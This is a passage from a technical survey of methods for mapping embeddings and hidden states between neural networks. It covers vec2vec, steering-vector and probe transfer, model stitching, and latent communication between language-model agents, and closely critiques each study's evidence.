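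Training adjusts all these parts together to satisfy several demands:

- *Adversarial losses.* Additional networks, called discriminators, learn to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool them. One pair of discriminators works on the final output and another on the common space.
- *Reconstruction loss.* A vector that enters the common space and returns to its own model should come back unchanged.
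- *Cycle-consistency loss.* A vector translated to the other model and back should also come back unchanged.
- *Vector space preservation.* The dot products between translated vectors should be consistent with those in the target space.

The adversarial losses alone would allow a translator to turn passages about football into vectors for passages about cooking, as long as its outputs as a whole resembled the target model's vectors. Cycle consistency doesn't rule this out, because translating back could undo the swap. Preserving dot products helps, since football and cooking are close to different topics. When Jha and colleagues removed either the cycle loss or the dot-product loss for one pair of models, the share of correct matches fell from 91% to zero.

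Vec2vec translated the embedding of a passage, and the match was correct if the nearest neighbour among the second model's embeddings of 8,192 passages came from the same passage. The five models were GTE, E5 and Stella, which build on BERT, Granite, which builds on RoBERTa, and GTR, which builds on T5. Between models built on different base models, vec2vec found the right passage 82% to 100% of the time. The results among the three BERT models, which are relatives in this report's terms, were 99% to 100%, but they are weak evidence for the method because these models' embeddings matched almost as well without translation.

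Jha and colleagues also report the average cosine between a translated vector and the correct one, a measure that is easy to misread. The table shows the results for translating GTR's embeddings into GTE's coordinates. Optimal transport is an older approach that matches two whole collections of vectors. It had an advantage in this test because it was given embeddings of the same passages from both models. Mini-vec2vec is a simpler successor to vec2vec.

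| Method | Average cosine | Correct passage found | Average rank among 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.87 | 93% | 2.3 |
| Optimal transport | 0.85 | 0% | 3,071 |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.51, after centring | 98% | 1.05 |

A cosine of 0.85 came with no correct matches. GTE's embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, so even a method that returned their average for every passage would get a high cosine. Centring subtracts this average. A cosine of 0.51 between centred vectors is then enough to pick one passage out of thousands, although it leaves about three quarters of the vector's squared length unexplained. Finding the right passage is therefore much easier than reproducing its vector, but a receiver that computes with the vector needs an accurate reproduction.

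Matching accuracy also drops on unfamiliar text. The researchers trained the translators on Wikipedia passages and tested them on hospital records. Between models with different foundations, the share of correct matches ranged from 1% to 60%. Stella's and GTE's embeddings still matched perfectly, so the records were distinct enough to tell apart. Translation could even reduce the share of correct matches. GTE's embeddings matched E5's for 98% of the records without translation, but for only 54% after vec2vec. Average cosines hardly changed.

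Some content survives translation. Jha and colleagues used a tool that reconstructs text from embeddings to recover information from up to 80% of a sample of 50 company emails, depending on the pair of models. The standard was lenient, since a language model judged only whether the reconstruction revealed anything about the original. One reconstruction turned an expense report awaiting approval into an "upcoming expense statement". A leak like this is a security concern for the database's owner, but the reconstruction is too inaccurate to be a good way to pass on the report.

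Training vec2vec is slow and unreliable. A run took one to seven days on a graphics card. Only 3 of 15 runs with unrelated models reached 80% correct matches in the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 runs with related models.

#### A linear map without pairs

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaces the adversarial training with a search for landmarks. The procedure combines anchors with Procrustes:

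1. Centre each model's embeddings and scale them to the same length.
2. Divide each collection into 20 clusters of similar embeddings.
3. Match the clusters by finding the order in which the table of similarities between one model's cluster centres best agrees with the other's.
4. Use the matched centres as anchors and compute relative representations. Repeat the clustering and matching 30 times and join the resulting lists, so that a few bad matches do little damage.
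5. Pair each embedding of the first model with the average of the 50 embeddings of the second model that have the most similar lists.
6. Fit a rotation to these artificial pairs with Procrustes.
7. Translate a sample with the rotation, pair each result with its nearest neighbours, fit a new rotation and average it with the old map. Repeat this many times, and finish with one round that uses clusters instead of individual neighbours.

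Because of the averaging in the last step, the final map is linear but no longer an exact rotation. It found the correct passage 96% to 100% of the time across the same five models, using about 26,000 embeddings from each and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. When it occasionally failed, it still got about 90% correct. Dar tested it on the same kind of passages it learned from, so it is unknown whether a linear map would hold up better than vec2vec on hospital records.

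Its success suggests that the spaces of these models differ by little more than a rotation, at least for telling Wikipedia passages apart. Jha and colleagues propose a broader, "strong" Platonic hypothesis that models with the same objective and kind of data, but different datasets and designs, converge so closely that one can learn to translate between them without paired examples. The results support this for text embeddings.

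A text embedding is much smaller than a language model's working state, however. For a 64-token passage, GTR produces 768 numbers, while Qwen3-4B's hidden states contain about 5.9 million across all layers. The embedding also comes from training that explicitly rewards placing similar passages close together, which these translators exploit. A working state has to encode word order, which name belongs to which fact, and what the model is about to write. Two passages can differ in all these respects and still be similar enough to get nearly the same embedding.

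### Steering one model with a direction from another

A match between the converted vectors and the second model's own doesn't show that the second model can use them. One way to test this is to convert a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states while it runs to make some behaviour more or less likely. They commonly compute it by averaging the hidden states over examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over examples that don't. If the converted vector has the same effect in the second model, the map has preserved something that the second model acts on.

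Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, tried this within two families of models, Llama 3 and GPT-2. Each model has an unembedding vector for every token, which turns the model's final hidden state into a score for that token. They used least squares to fit a matrix that maps one model's unembedding vectors to the other's over 100,000 tokens, then multiplied the steering vector by this matrix. Fitting the matrix therefore requires no texts, only a shared list of tokens.

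Lee and colleagues moved vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion. They measured how likely the larger model was to choose the answer that showed the behaviour in questions with two options. The transferred vector usually changed this likelihood much as the model's own vector did, at various strengths. In a test of GPT-2 on 1,199 prompts, subtracting a transferred toxicity vector usually reduced toxic text about as much as subtracting the model's own.

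These comparisons used the model's own vector and, for GPT-2, no steering, so they don't show how much effect a random direction of the same strength would have. This matters especially for toxicity, because steering that garbles the text may also make it less toxic. The models in a family also share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data, though this doesn't guarantee similarity. Among the Gemma 2 models, the angles between token embeddings agreed poorly.

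Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, worked with hidden states instead. They ran Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens and fitted an affine map from a layer of the smaller model to one at a similar relative depth in the larger. They then used the map to transfer steering vectors. On multiple-choice tasks, they compared the larger model's preference for one answer under the transferred vector with its preference under its own steering vector. For most tasks, the two preferences correlated strongly across questions.

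That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model answers the same questions in both conditions. With no steering, the correlation would be exactly 1, so a weak or useless steering vector could leave it high. A separate test gives stronger evidence because it measures a change in behaviour. A transferred vector suppressed refusals about as well as the larger model's own vector, although the test used only 15 answers at each strength.

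There is also a flaw in how they apply the map. For a state h, the converted state is Ah + p, where p is a constant. A steering vector is the difference between two averages of states, so the constant should cancel:

(Ah₁ + p) − (Ah₂ + p) = A(h₁ − h₂).

Bello and colleagues add p to the converted steering vector anyway, so every transferred vector contains the same offset, whatever the behaviour. Steering with p alone would have shown how much that offset contributed. They also mention concurrent work by Oozeer and others, who mostly used a nonlinear map and got mixed or negative results with affine maps.

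#### Across families and kinds of data

Murphy and Brostow go further, with separately trained models from five families. They don't derive their directions from examples of a behaviour. For each word, they ask which change to the hidden state at a given layer would most increase the model's tendency to produce that word, at the same position or later. To compute it, they average the derivatives of the final hidden states with respect to the state at that layer over many texts, which gives a matrix J. If u is the word's unembedding vector, the direction is

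v = Jᵀu.

They call the collection of these directions a model's J-space. In 23 language models with 160 million to 32 billion weights, they compared the angles between the directions for 1,456 words. Late in the networks, the average debiased CKA between models from different families was 0.78, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. The unembedding vectors alone gave 0.64, so much of the agreement is already present where the models output words, and earlier layers add to it. Within families, agreement rose with size up to about a billion weights and then levelled off.

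For the causal test, the researchers fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry the directions for 300 other words from one language model to another. The test words shared no stems with the fitting words, so the rotation could not succeed on "runner" just because it had been fitted on "run". It retained 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map, found with ridge regression. This percentage only compares the two maps, and would be the same whether both steered well or both steered badly. The researchers included the right controls for judging how well the maps steered, among them a random direction, the receiver's own vector and a rotation fitted to wrongly paired words.

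The rotations also worked between language models and models that process images. Murphy and Brostow took Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, and subtracted its direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant". They rotated the result into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-2B, which takes both pictures and text as input, and added it while the model processed a photograph of a dog. The model then identified an elephant. The change occurred only for the part of the picture where they added the vector, which is good evidence that the vector had a specific meaning. Qwen3-VL was trained on pictures paired with text, but similar transfers worked with image classifiers trained without text. In those classifiers, a word's rotated direction raised the score of the matching class above almost all others.

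These results are the strongest evidence so far that a model can use a direction taken from a separately trained one. They cover only single common words, each of which already has a counterpart in the other model. A message such as "the second contract replaces the first, except for clause 4" involves many directions combined in a particular way, and steering with one word at a time doesn't test whether a rotation preserves that combination.

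### Probes and steering vectors need different formulas

Researchers also transfer probes from one model to another. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a hidden state, such as whether a statement is true. A linear probe has a weight vector w and scores a state h by the dot product w·h. The weight vector generally has to be converted differently from a steering vector, even though both have as many entries as the hidden state.

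Suppose the second model's state is h′ = Mh for an invertible matrix M. A steering vector δ is a change to a state, so it converts as states do: M(h + δ) = Mh + Mδ, and the new vector is Mδ. A probe has to give the same score as before. We need w′·(Mh) = w·h for every h, which requires

w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw.

Applying the steering formula to a probe gives the wrong score, as we can see with networks A and C from the first section. C's activation is A's multiplied by M = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], so A's (4, 2) becomes (10, 6). If we use A's outgoing weights, (1, 3), as a probe, the score is 10. The probe formula turns them into (−2, 5), which are C's outgoing weights, and the score is again 10. The steering formula would turn them into (5, 4), and the score would be 74.

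Adding the steering vector (1, 0) to A's activation raises A's output by 1. The steering formula converts this vector to (2, 1), and adding that to C's activation also raises C's output by 1, since −2·2 + 5·1 = 1. The probe formula would instead give (1, −1), which lowers C's output by 7.

For a rotation, (M⁻¹)ᵀ equals M, so the two formulas agree. They differ if M involves any stretching. For example, if M triples a coordinate, the steering vector's entry for that coordinate must triple, while the probe's must shrink to a third.

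A linear map between models of different widths has no inverse, but its transpose can still carry a probe in the opposite direction. If A converts a sender's state h into a receiver's state Ah, a receiver's probe w scores the converted state as w·(Ah), which equals (Aᵀw)·h. So Aᵀw is the same probe for the sender's states. To carry a sender's probe to the receiver, one fits a second map from the receiver's states to the sender's and uses its transpose.

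Lee and colleagues fitted their map to unembedding vectors, which are probes because the model takes their dot product with a state. They then applied the map to steering vectors, which are added to states. This is strictly correct only if the models' states differ by a rotation and perhaps an overall scale. Their success suggests that related models nearly meet this condition. Murphy and Brostow fit and transfer the same kind of vector, so their transfers don't depend on it. They point out that a word's direction in J-space transforms like a probe, and that the angles between such directions agree across models only if the change of coordinates is a rotation up to scale. The high CKA and the small advantage of the best linear map over a rotation both suggest that the change is close to this, at least for the directions that promote common words.

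### How many features do two models share?

A map between whole states doesn't show which parts of the states correspond. To look at parts, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a model's hidden states. The autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called features, and approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of just a few of them. Many features have a recognisable subject, such as dogs or text in French. If two models had the same features, an adapter would only need to learn which feature in one model matches which feature in the other.

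Bello and colleagues tested this with a published dictionary of 16,384 features for each of the two Gemma models. They fitted a matrix to convert the larger model's features into the smaller model's, with a remaining error of about 114. Because this error is small per entry and far below the error for random matrices, they conclude that the two dictionaries are close to linearly related.

A short calculation gives a different answer. The features in such dictionaries usually have length 1, so the squared length of all 16,384 together is 16,384. The larger model's features have 3,584 coordinates. Even if the two dictionaries have nothing to do with each other, a least-squares fit with 3,584 adjustable numbers for each column can be expected to explain 3,584/16,384 of that total by chance. The expected error is then

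√(16,384 − 3,584) = √12,800 ≈ 113.

The observed error is what unrelated dictionaries would produce. The random matrices are a fair comparison only if their rows also have length 1. Rows of 2,304 random numbers with variance 1 would be 48 times as long, which alone would raise the error to about 5,400.

The test couldn't have detected shared features even if the models had them, because the fit assumes that feature 500 of one model corresponds to feature 500 of the other. The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, like the order of units in a layer. So the result is not evidence that the models differ.

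Their steering test with features is more encouraging. They learned a map from the smaller model's feature weights directly to the larger model's hidden states, and used it to transfer three features, for capital letters, French and mentions of dogs. These steered the larger model better than converted hidden-state vectors did. But three clear features can't show what share of the dictionary would transfer, and both models come from the same family.

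A crosscoder avoids the problem of order by learning a single dictionary for both models. Each feature has one direction in each model, and its weight on a given input is the same for both, so corresponding features share an entry. Bello and colleagues note that researchers have used crosscoders to compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Because the tuned model is trained from the base model, a high share of common features between them is weak evidence about separately trained models.

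The method can also overstate how much any two models share. The dictionary has a limited number of entries, and an entry that helps reconstruct both models' states reduces the total error more than one that helps with only one. Training therefore tends to leave out features that only one model has. Even if 90% of the entries are shared, the models may still differ in much that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. A fair estimate has to count this unreconstructed part separately for each model, since it is likely to contain some of the information that a sender has and the receiver lacks.

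## Stitching two networks to test whether states are interchangeable

Model stitching tests the whole state that a sender would pass on, whereas steering tests one direction at a time. Stitching runs the early layers of one network, converts their output with a small trained layer, and feeds the result to the late layers of another network. If the combination does a task about as well as the second network does alone, the second network can use the first one's states, at least for that task.

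### The stitched network

Let A be the sender and B the receiver. A≤i(x) is the state that A's first i layers compute for an input x, and B>j is the function that B's layers after layer j compute. The stitching layer S connects them, so the stitched network is

F(x) = B>j(S(A≤i(x))).

A and B stay frozen, meaning that training changes only S. The stitching penalty compares the best such network with B on its own:

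penalty = (lowest error of F over all allowed S) − (error of B).

A penalty of 0.03 means three more errors per hundred inputs when A's early layers replace B's. A negative penalty means that B does better with A's early layers than with its own. To run the test, a researcher has to do four things:

1. Choose the layers i and j. If the networks share a design, these are usually layers at the same depth.
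2. Restrict the stitching layer. The usual choice is an affine map, applied in the same way to every token of a text or every position in an image.
3. Choose the training target. In task loss matching, S learns to make F produce the correct labels or B's own outputs. In direct matching, S is fitted to B's own states at layer j, like the maps in the previous section, and B's later layers play no part in the training.
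4. Train S on one set of inputs and measure the penalty on another.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, explain why the stitching layer should be trainable but weak. Without the layer, the test would fail even for two networks that differ only in the order of their units. But when they retrained all of B's later layers, the test could fail to distinguish a trained sender from one with random weights, because the retrained layers learned the task themselves.

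### Networks that stitch

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015, using image classifiers. They found that certain early layers of a network trained on photographs of places were compatible with AlexNet, another classifier. Many of their stitched networks came close to the originals' accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues extended the test to every depth. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, using ResNets of several widths and depths, a small five-layer network and a vision transformer. Within each pair, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points wherever they joined the networks. They got a similar result when the two networks shared no training images.

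They also stitched networks with different training objectives. The receiver was a ResNet-50 trained to classify labelled ImageNet photographs. The senders had the same design but were trained on unlabelled pictures by three self-supervised methods, SimCLR, SwAV and DINO. The penalty was at most about 5 points. In a smaller version on CIFAR-10, it never exceeded 3 points, although CKA between the two networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. The differences that lowered CKA evidently had little effect on classification.

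Better senders even improved weaker receivers. A network trained on 10,000 pictures became more accurate when it received states from one trained on 25,000. Networks that were wider or trained for longer also made better senders. This is encouraging for exchanging states, because a weak model could benefit from a strong one's states without retraining. But all these experiments used image classifiers, and the networks in each pair had the same design or differed only in width.

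Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, stitched together networks trained on different tasks. The sender had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and the receiver had learned to recognise 40 attributes of celebrities' faces. Most of the attributes are unbalanced, so always guessing the more common answer gives 87.6% of the receiver's accuracy. At the last join, the stitched network kept 97% of the receiver's accuracy. The stitch therefore lost about 3 of the 12.4 points that separate the receiver from that baseline, or nearly a quarter.

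### High scores for the wrong reason

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) took 16 small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and joined every block of each network to every block of every other, resizing the states where necessary. A sender's layer stitched well, often with around 90% accuracy, to its counterpart and to practically every earlier layer of the receiver. A state from near the end of one network could therefore replace one from near the beginning of another. If stitching measured similarity, such distant layers should have stitched badly.

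One explanation is that the sender has already computed the answer by its late layers. The stitch then only needs to give the receiver a state that leads to the same answer, even if it looks nothing like what the receiver's early layers would have produced. Hernandez and colleagues called this the hacking hypothesis. They tested it by measuring how far the stitched states were from the receiver's own, but the distances were not large enough to confirm it. They also considered an innocent explanation, that the networks keep most of the detail of a picture through all their layers.

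Networks A and C from the first section show how such a hack can work. C's output is −2 times its first unit plus 5 times its second. For the input (3, 1), A's activation is (4, 2), C's is (10, 6), and the correct output is 10. A stitch that reproduced C's own activation would convert (4, 2) into (10, 6). But a stitch trained only on the output could set C's first unit to 0 and its second to a fifth of the correct output, which gives (0, 2). C would then output 5·2 = 10, and its output would be correct for every other input too.

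If all inputs are positive, C's first unit is never 0 in normal operation, so C would never produce any of these stitched states itself. The stitch also reduces two numbers to one, so a second task that needed the other number would fail, even though the penalty on the first task is zero.

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found good evidence that trained stitches behave like this. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they checked whether the layer scored as most similar to it in the same network was the layer itself, as it should be. They also repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test of matching layers between networks.

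| Score | ResNet, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet, other network | Transformer, other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Random choice | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

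Under task loss matching, three quarters of the transformer layers scored as more similar to some other layer than to themselves. The low figures between different transformers are weaker evidence, since every measure performed poorly there.

To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to recognise states that the layer would not normally produce. The detectors could usually tell the states produced by task loss matching from the receiver's own, often perfectly. This happened even in some cases where the stitch joined a layer to itself and started as the identity, which was already a perfect solution. Direct matching produced normal-looking states whenever it gave high accuracy.

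Stitching can also succeed between networks that rely on different evidence. Smith, Mannering and Marcu showed this in 2025 with networks trained to use different visual cues, such as colour. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, repeated the experiment with a sender trained on pictures with a few added pixels whose colour indicated the class. The sender did barely better than chance without those pixels, but on pictures that had them, its deep layers stitched well to a normal network that had never needed them.

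In an exchange, a receiver can therefore get the right message from a sender that derived it from an unreliable cue. The stitched network would misclassify a picture of a cat with the pixels for "truck", but a test in which the pixels always match the picture would not reveal this flaw. In another experiment, the stitching layer learned to use coloured pixels that neither network had seen in training, so some of a stitched network's accuracy may come from its stitching layer.

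### Controls and stricter targets

A simple control is to replace the sender with an untrained network. If the stitch still works, the stitching layer and the receiver can do the task without anything a sender has learned. Bansal et al. and Hernandez et al. both ran this control, and stitches from deep random layers failed, as expected. Stitches from the earliest random layers often worked, however, probably because most of the image is still recoverable after a few random layers. A low penalty at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing. The control also can't detect the hack described above, which requires a sender whose states already contain the answer.

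Direct matching makes the hack harder because it trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own states. But it can be too strict, because it treats every part of the state as equally important. Csiszárik and colleagues found that direct matching worked well at many layers but ruined accuracy at several others where task loss matching succeeded. When they limited both kinds of stitch to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, the one trained on task loss did better each time, so the directions along which states vary most are not necessarily the ones that matter most for the receiver's accuracy.

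Functional latent alignment, a compromise proposed by Athanasiadis and colleagues, compares the stitched network's state with B's own state for the same input at every layer from j through the next-to-last. It divides the distance between the two states at each layer by the size of B's state, then averages the results across layers. An error at layer j therefore counts more if later layers carry it forward, because it is measured again at each one. In their tests with ResNets, this method usually gave closer agreement with B than direct matching did.

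Neither target solved the problem of different cues. On the marked pictures, the sender's states and the receiver's states both depend on the class, so a map between them can be accurate for the wrong reason. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore change the training pictures as well:

1. For each training picture x, start from random noise and adjust it until A's early layers give almost the same state for it as for x. Call the result x′.
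2. Train the stitch on x′, using B's response to x′ as the target.
3. Test the stitched network on ordinary pictures.

If A relies only on the coloured pixels, x′ can differ from x in almost everything else. B, which relies on the animal, will then respond quite differently to x′ and x, and the stitch will learn a useless map. With this method, agreement between the stitched network and B soon fell to chance for the sender that relied on the coloured pixels, but remained higher for senders trained on ordinary pictures. The method also greatly reduced the use of cues new to both networks. It doesn't work if the targets are the original labels, because those don't depend on how B responds to x′.

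The test is very demanding. Two networks may respond alike to all real pictures and still fail it because they disagree about altered noise, even though an exchange may only ever involve real inputs. The method would also need changes for language models, because words can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, objects that stitching works in only one direction and may draw on parts of the sender's state that don't affect the sender's own behaviour. His alternative learns a rotation for each model that separates the part of the state that affects behaviour from the rest. It then swaps only that part and requires the swap to work both ways. This is a sensible way to test whether two models do a task alike, but an exchange needs less, because a message only has to travel in one direction and information the sender doesn't use could still help the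 receiver.

### Stitching language models

Predicting text is a harder test than sorting pictures into ten classes, because a stitch can't succeed by passing on one of ten answers. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined a smaller and a larger model in each of three families. They used direct matching and trained the maps in both directions together so that each would roughly undo the other. The table gives the average next-token loss on web text, where lower is better.

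| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million weights | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2, 2 and 9 billion weights | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals. The GPT-2 results support this description best. For Gemma, stitching the smaller model into the larger one raises the loss by 0.92 compared with the larger model alone. The stitched model therefore gives the correct next token, on geometric average, about 40% of the probability that the larger model gives it.

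In every pair, the stitched network predicted text no better than the sender would have with its own remaining layers. The smaller models also did worse with the larger models' states than with their own, unlike the image networks that improved with better senders. Training the stitches on predictions might have lowered these losses, but it would also have allowed the hacks that direct matching discourages.

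Converting a smaller model's state into the larger model's coordinates and back raised the smaller model's loss by less than 1%. This shows the maps preserve the information, but not that the larger model can use it. A narrow state fits easily into a wider one, and the training explicitly rewarded the maps for recovering the original state.

Some features transferred much better than others. Chen and colleagues studied this in the GPT-2 pair by carrying a sparse autoencoder's features from the smaller model to the larger. They had another language model rewrite sentences to change the content but keep the structure, for example by turning a list of fruit into a list of pets. They classed features that were active in every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural, and the rest, such as one for food, as semantic. For each feature, they then measured how well its estimated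 contributions to the next token correlated between the two models.

Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. A few features with known functions kept those functions after transfer, including two that affect the model's certainty about the next token. In the Gemma pair, steering vectors that control the language of a reply also worked well for some languages and barely for others, and they tended to work better for more common languages.

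This pattern is awkward for exchanging states, because a receiver that reads the same text can work out the structure itself. The sender mostly contributes meaning, which the stitch transfers least predictably. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, which a smaller model would have no direction for. The evidence is limited. The correlations don't show that a feature has the same effect in both models, and features were sometimes wrongly classified as structural or semantic. Each pair of models also shared a tokenizer and training data, so stitching could well work worse between models from different companies.

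### What a similarity score guarantees

A high similarity score can limit the stitching penalty. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) bounds the error in terms of kernel alignment, which is CKA without the centring. The bound requires the receiver's later layers to be Lipschitz, meaning that a change in their input can change their output by at most a fixed multiple of the size of that change.

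A simple version of the idea uses linear regression instead of kernel alignment. Let V be the total variance of B's states at layer j, and let R² be the share of it that the best linear map from A's states predicts. The average squared distance between a converted state and B's own is then (1 − R²)V. If moving a state by a distance d can change the loss by at most κd, it follows that

stitching penalty ≤ κ · √((1 − R²) · V),

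with the penalty measured as a loss instead of a percentage of errors. If linear CKA is 1, then R² is 1 too, and the penalty can't be positive.

The guarantee is weak when the score is less than perfect. Because of the square root, an R² of 0.99 still leaves a tenth of √V, and κ may be large in a deep network. The bound also works in only one direction, so a low score doesn't prove that a stitch will fail. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself and trained the stitching layer to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed.

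If only B's final linear layer remains after the join, it merges with the stitching layer into one linear classifier on A's states. That classifier can do well no matter how B arranges its own states, so its success shows only that A's states contain the answer.

### Reading a claim that two models stitch

- Check how the models are related. Most of the evidence comes from image networks of one design or language models of one family.
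- Find out where the join is. Very early and very late joins can succeed without much similarity between the models.
- Look for the training target. Success after direct matching is better evidence than success after training on the task.
- Compare the stitched network with the receiver alone, the sender alone and the best simple guess.
- Look for an untrained sender as a control, and for a test of whether the converted states resemble the receiver's own.
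- Ask whether the test included inputs on which the models' usual cues disagree, and a task that played no part in training the stitch.
- Take a failure seriously if the stitching layer had a good start. Csiszárik and colleagues found that training from random values sometimes got stuck, while starting from the least-squares map worked consistently.

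## Choosing which internal states to send and how much of them

A stitched network passes on one layer's states for the whole input. A model sending a message to another model can choose states from one layer or all of them, for one token or thousands. The table compares the main options with sending text. The sizes are for Qwen3-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, at two bytes each. A KiB is 1,024 bytes, and a position is one place in the model's sequence, usually a token.

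| What the sender transmits | What the sender computes | Where the receiver inserts it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A message, token by token | At the input, as tokens | A few bytes per token |
| Averaged embeddings | A message, with an average of embeddings in place of each token | At the input, as embeddings | 8 KiB per step |
| One activation | Its prompt, up to a middle layer | In a middle layer, at the last token of its own prompt | 8 KiB in total |
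| KV cache | Its prompt and any further steps | Before its own cache, at every layer | 144 KiB per position |
| A sequence of hidden states | A message, of which it keeps the last layer's states | At the input, before its prompt | 8 KiB per state |

The cache figure comes from *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026). In *Beyond Tokens*, Liu (2026) surveys eighteen systems and sorts them by carrier in much the same way. Liu warns against ranking them by their published scores, because the models, hardware and baselines differ. The systems also differ in how closely the sender and receiver are related, and in most of the early successes the two were copies of the same model.

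### Averaged embeddings and single activations

When a model writes text, it reduces its probabilities for all tokens to one chosen token. CIPHER (Pham et al., 2024) instead sends the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. If the sender gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4, it sends 0.6 times the embedding of "yes" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "no". This tells the receiver how confident the sender is. Both models need the same tokenizer and embedding table, which mostly limits the method to copies and close relatives. Ramesh and Li (2025) report in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* that CIPHER outperformed debate in text, where models read each other's answers and revise their own. But CIPHER saves no computation, because the sender still produces a vector for every token it would have written.

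Ramesh and Li send a single activation instead:

1. Run the sender on its prompt up to layer 26 and keep the activation of the last token, which can draw on the whole prompt.
2. Run the receiver on its own prompt up to layer 26.
3. Replace the activation of the receiver's last token with the sender's.
4. Run the receiver's remaining layers and let it write its answer.

Ramesh and Li first tried sending an activation between two copies of LLaMA-3.2-3B. In one game, the sender reads that Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens, and the receiver has to name the country she is in. The receiver answered none of 100 such questions correctly without a message, 69 with a text message and 78 with the activation. A single model that saw both prompts got 84. So one activation can carry a fact that the receiver lacks. The advantage over text is less certain, since the margin of error with 100 questions is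 about eight points either way. They also used this game and a similar one to choose the layers from 900 possible pairs.

The paper's best-known result, an improvement of up to 27.0% over text with less than a quarter of the compute, comes from a different test, in which LLaMA-3.2-3B sent an activation to LLaMA-3.1-8B and both models saw the question. The 27.0% is the relative gain on formal logic, where accuracy was 37% with text debate and 47% with the activation. The larger model alone got 42%. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, text debate scored 75% and the activation 64%. The compute estimate assumes that the models run without a KV cache, so it doesn't reflect the compute needed in normal use.

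Some of the baselines are suspiciously low. On four-option professional law questions, the smaller model alone scored 0% and the larger one 20%, although guessing would give 25%. The models probably often failed to answer in the expected format, so anything that changed the format of the answer could raise the score.

It is also unclear how the larger model could use the activation. The method writes the smaller model's 3,072 numbers over the last 3,072 of the larger model's 4,096. Meta made the 3B model by pruning the 8B one and training it further, but that gives no reason for coordinate 1 in the smaller model to match coordinate 1,025 in the larger one. The larger model keeps its own states for every token except the last, so it may have answered mainly from those.

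Ramesh and Li repeated the test without an adapter on separately trained models from the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma families. They suggest that the Platonic hypothesis might explain why this works, but even two models with identical geometry would usually have different coordinates. The activation did not always help. When Qwen-2.5-1.5B sent its activation to Gemma-2-2B, Gemma's score for writing factual biographies fell from 83.0 to 73.0. Text debate scored only 49.3, but that figure averages both models' final answers, while the activation method's score counts only the receiver's.

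They also fitted a linear map from LLaMA-3.2-3B to LLaMA-3.1-8B on 3,072 sentences. The map improved four of the seven reasoning scores and lowered the other three. Each output coordinate has 3,072 weights, as many as there are sentences, so the map could easily overfit.

### Whole caches

A receiver that gets a KV cache can attend to the sender's text as if it had read the text itself. Liu distinguishes systems that use this to save computation from those that use it to convey a message. DroidSpeak is in the first group and works with related fine-tuned models. The receiver recomputes a few important layers and reuses the sender's cache for the rest. KVComm, by Shi and others, sends the cache for every position, but only in selected layers. It has no adapter, so it works only between models with compatible caches, which in practice means copies of the same model or related models.

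LatentMAS sends a message in the fuller sense, because its cache also contains the sender's reasoning. It builds on Coconut, a method by Hao and others. Normally a model ends each step by choosing a token, and the token's embedding becomes the next input. Coconut instead uses the last layer's hidden state as the next input, so the model can reason for many steps without writing anything. Hao and others train the model to use these hidden states, because models normally take embeddings as input.

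*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the training by converting each hidden state before feeding it back. The matrix U holds the vectors the model uses to score tokens, and E holds the tokens' embeddings, with one row per token in each. The method uses least squares to find a matrix W that brings UW closest to E, then multiplies each hidden state by W. Qwen3-4B uses the same table for U and E, so W is the identity and the conversion changes nothing.

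LatentMAS usually runs four agents in a row: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver.

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions, which fills its cache.
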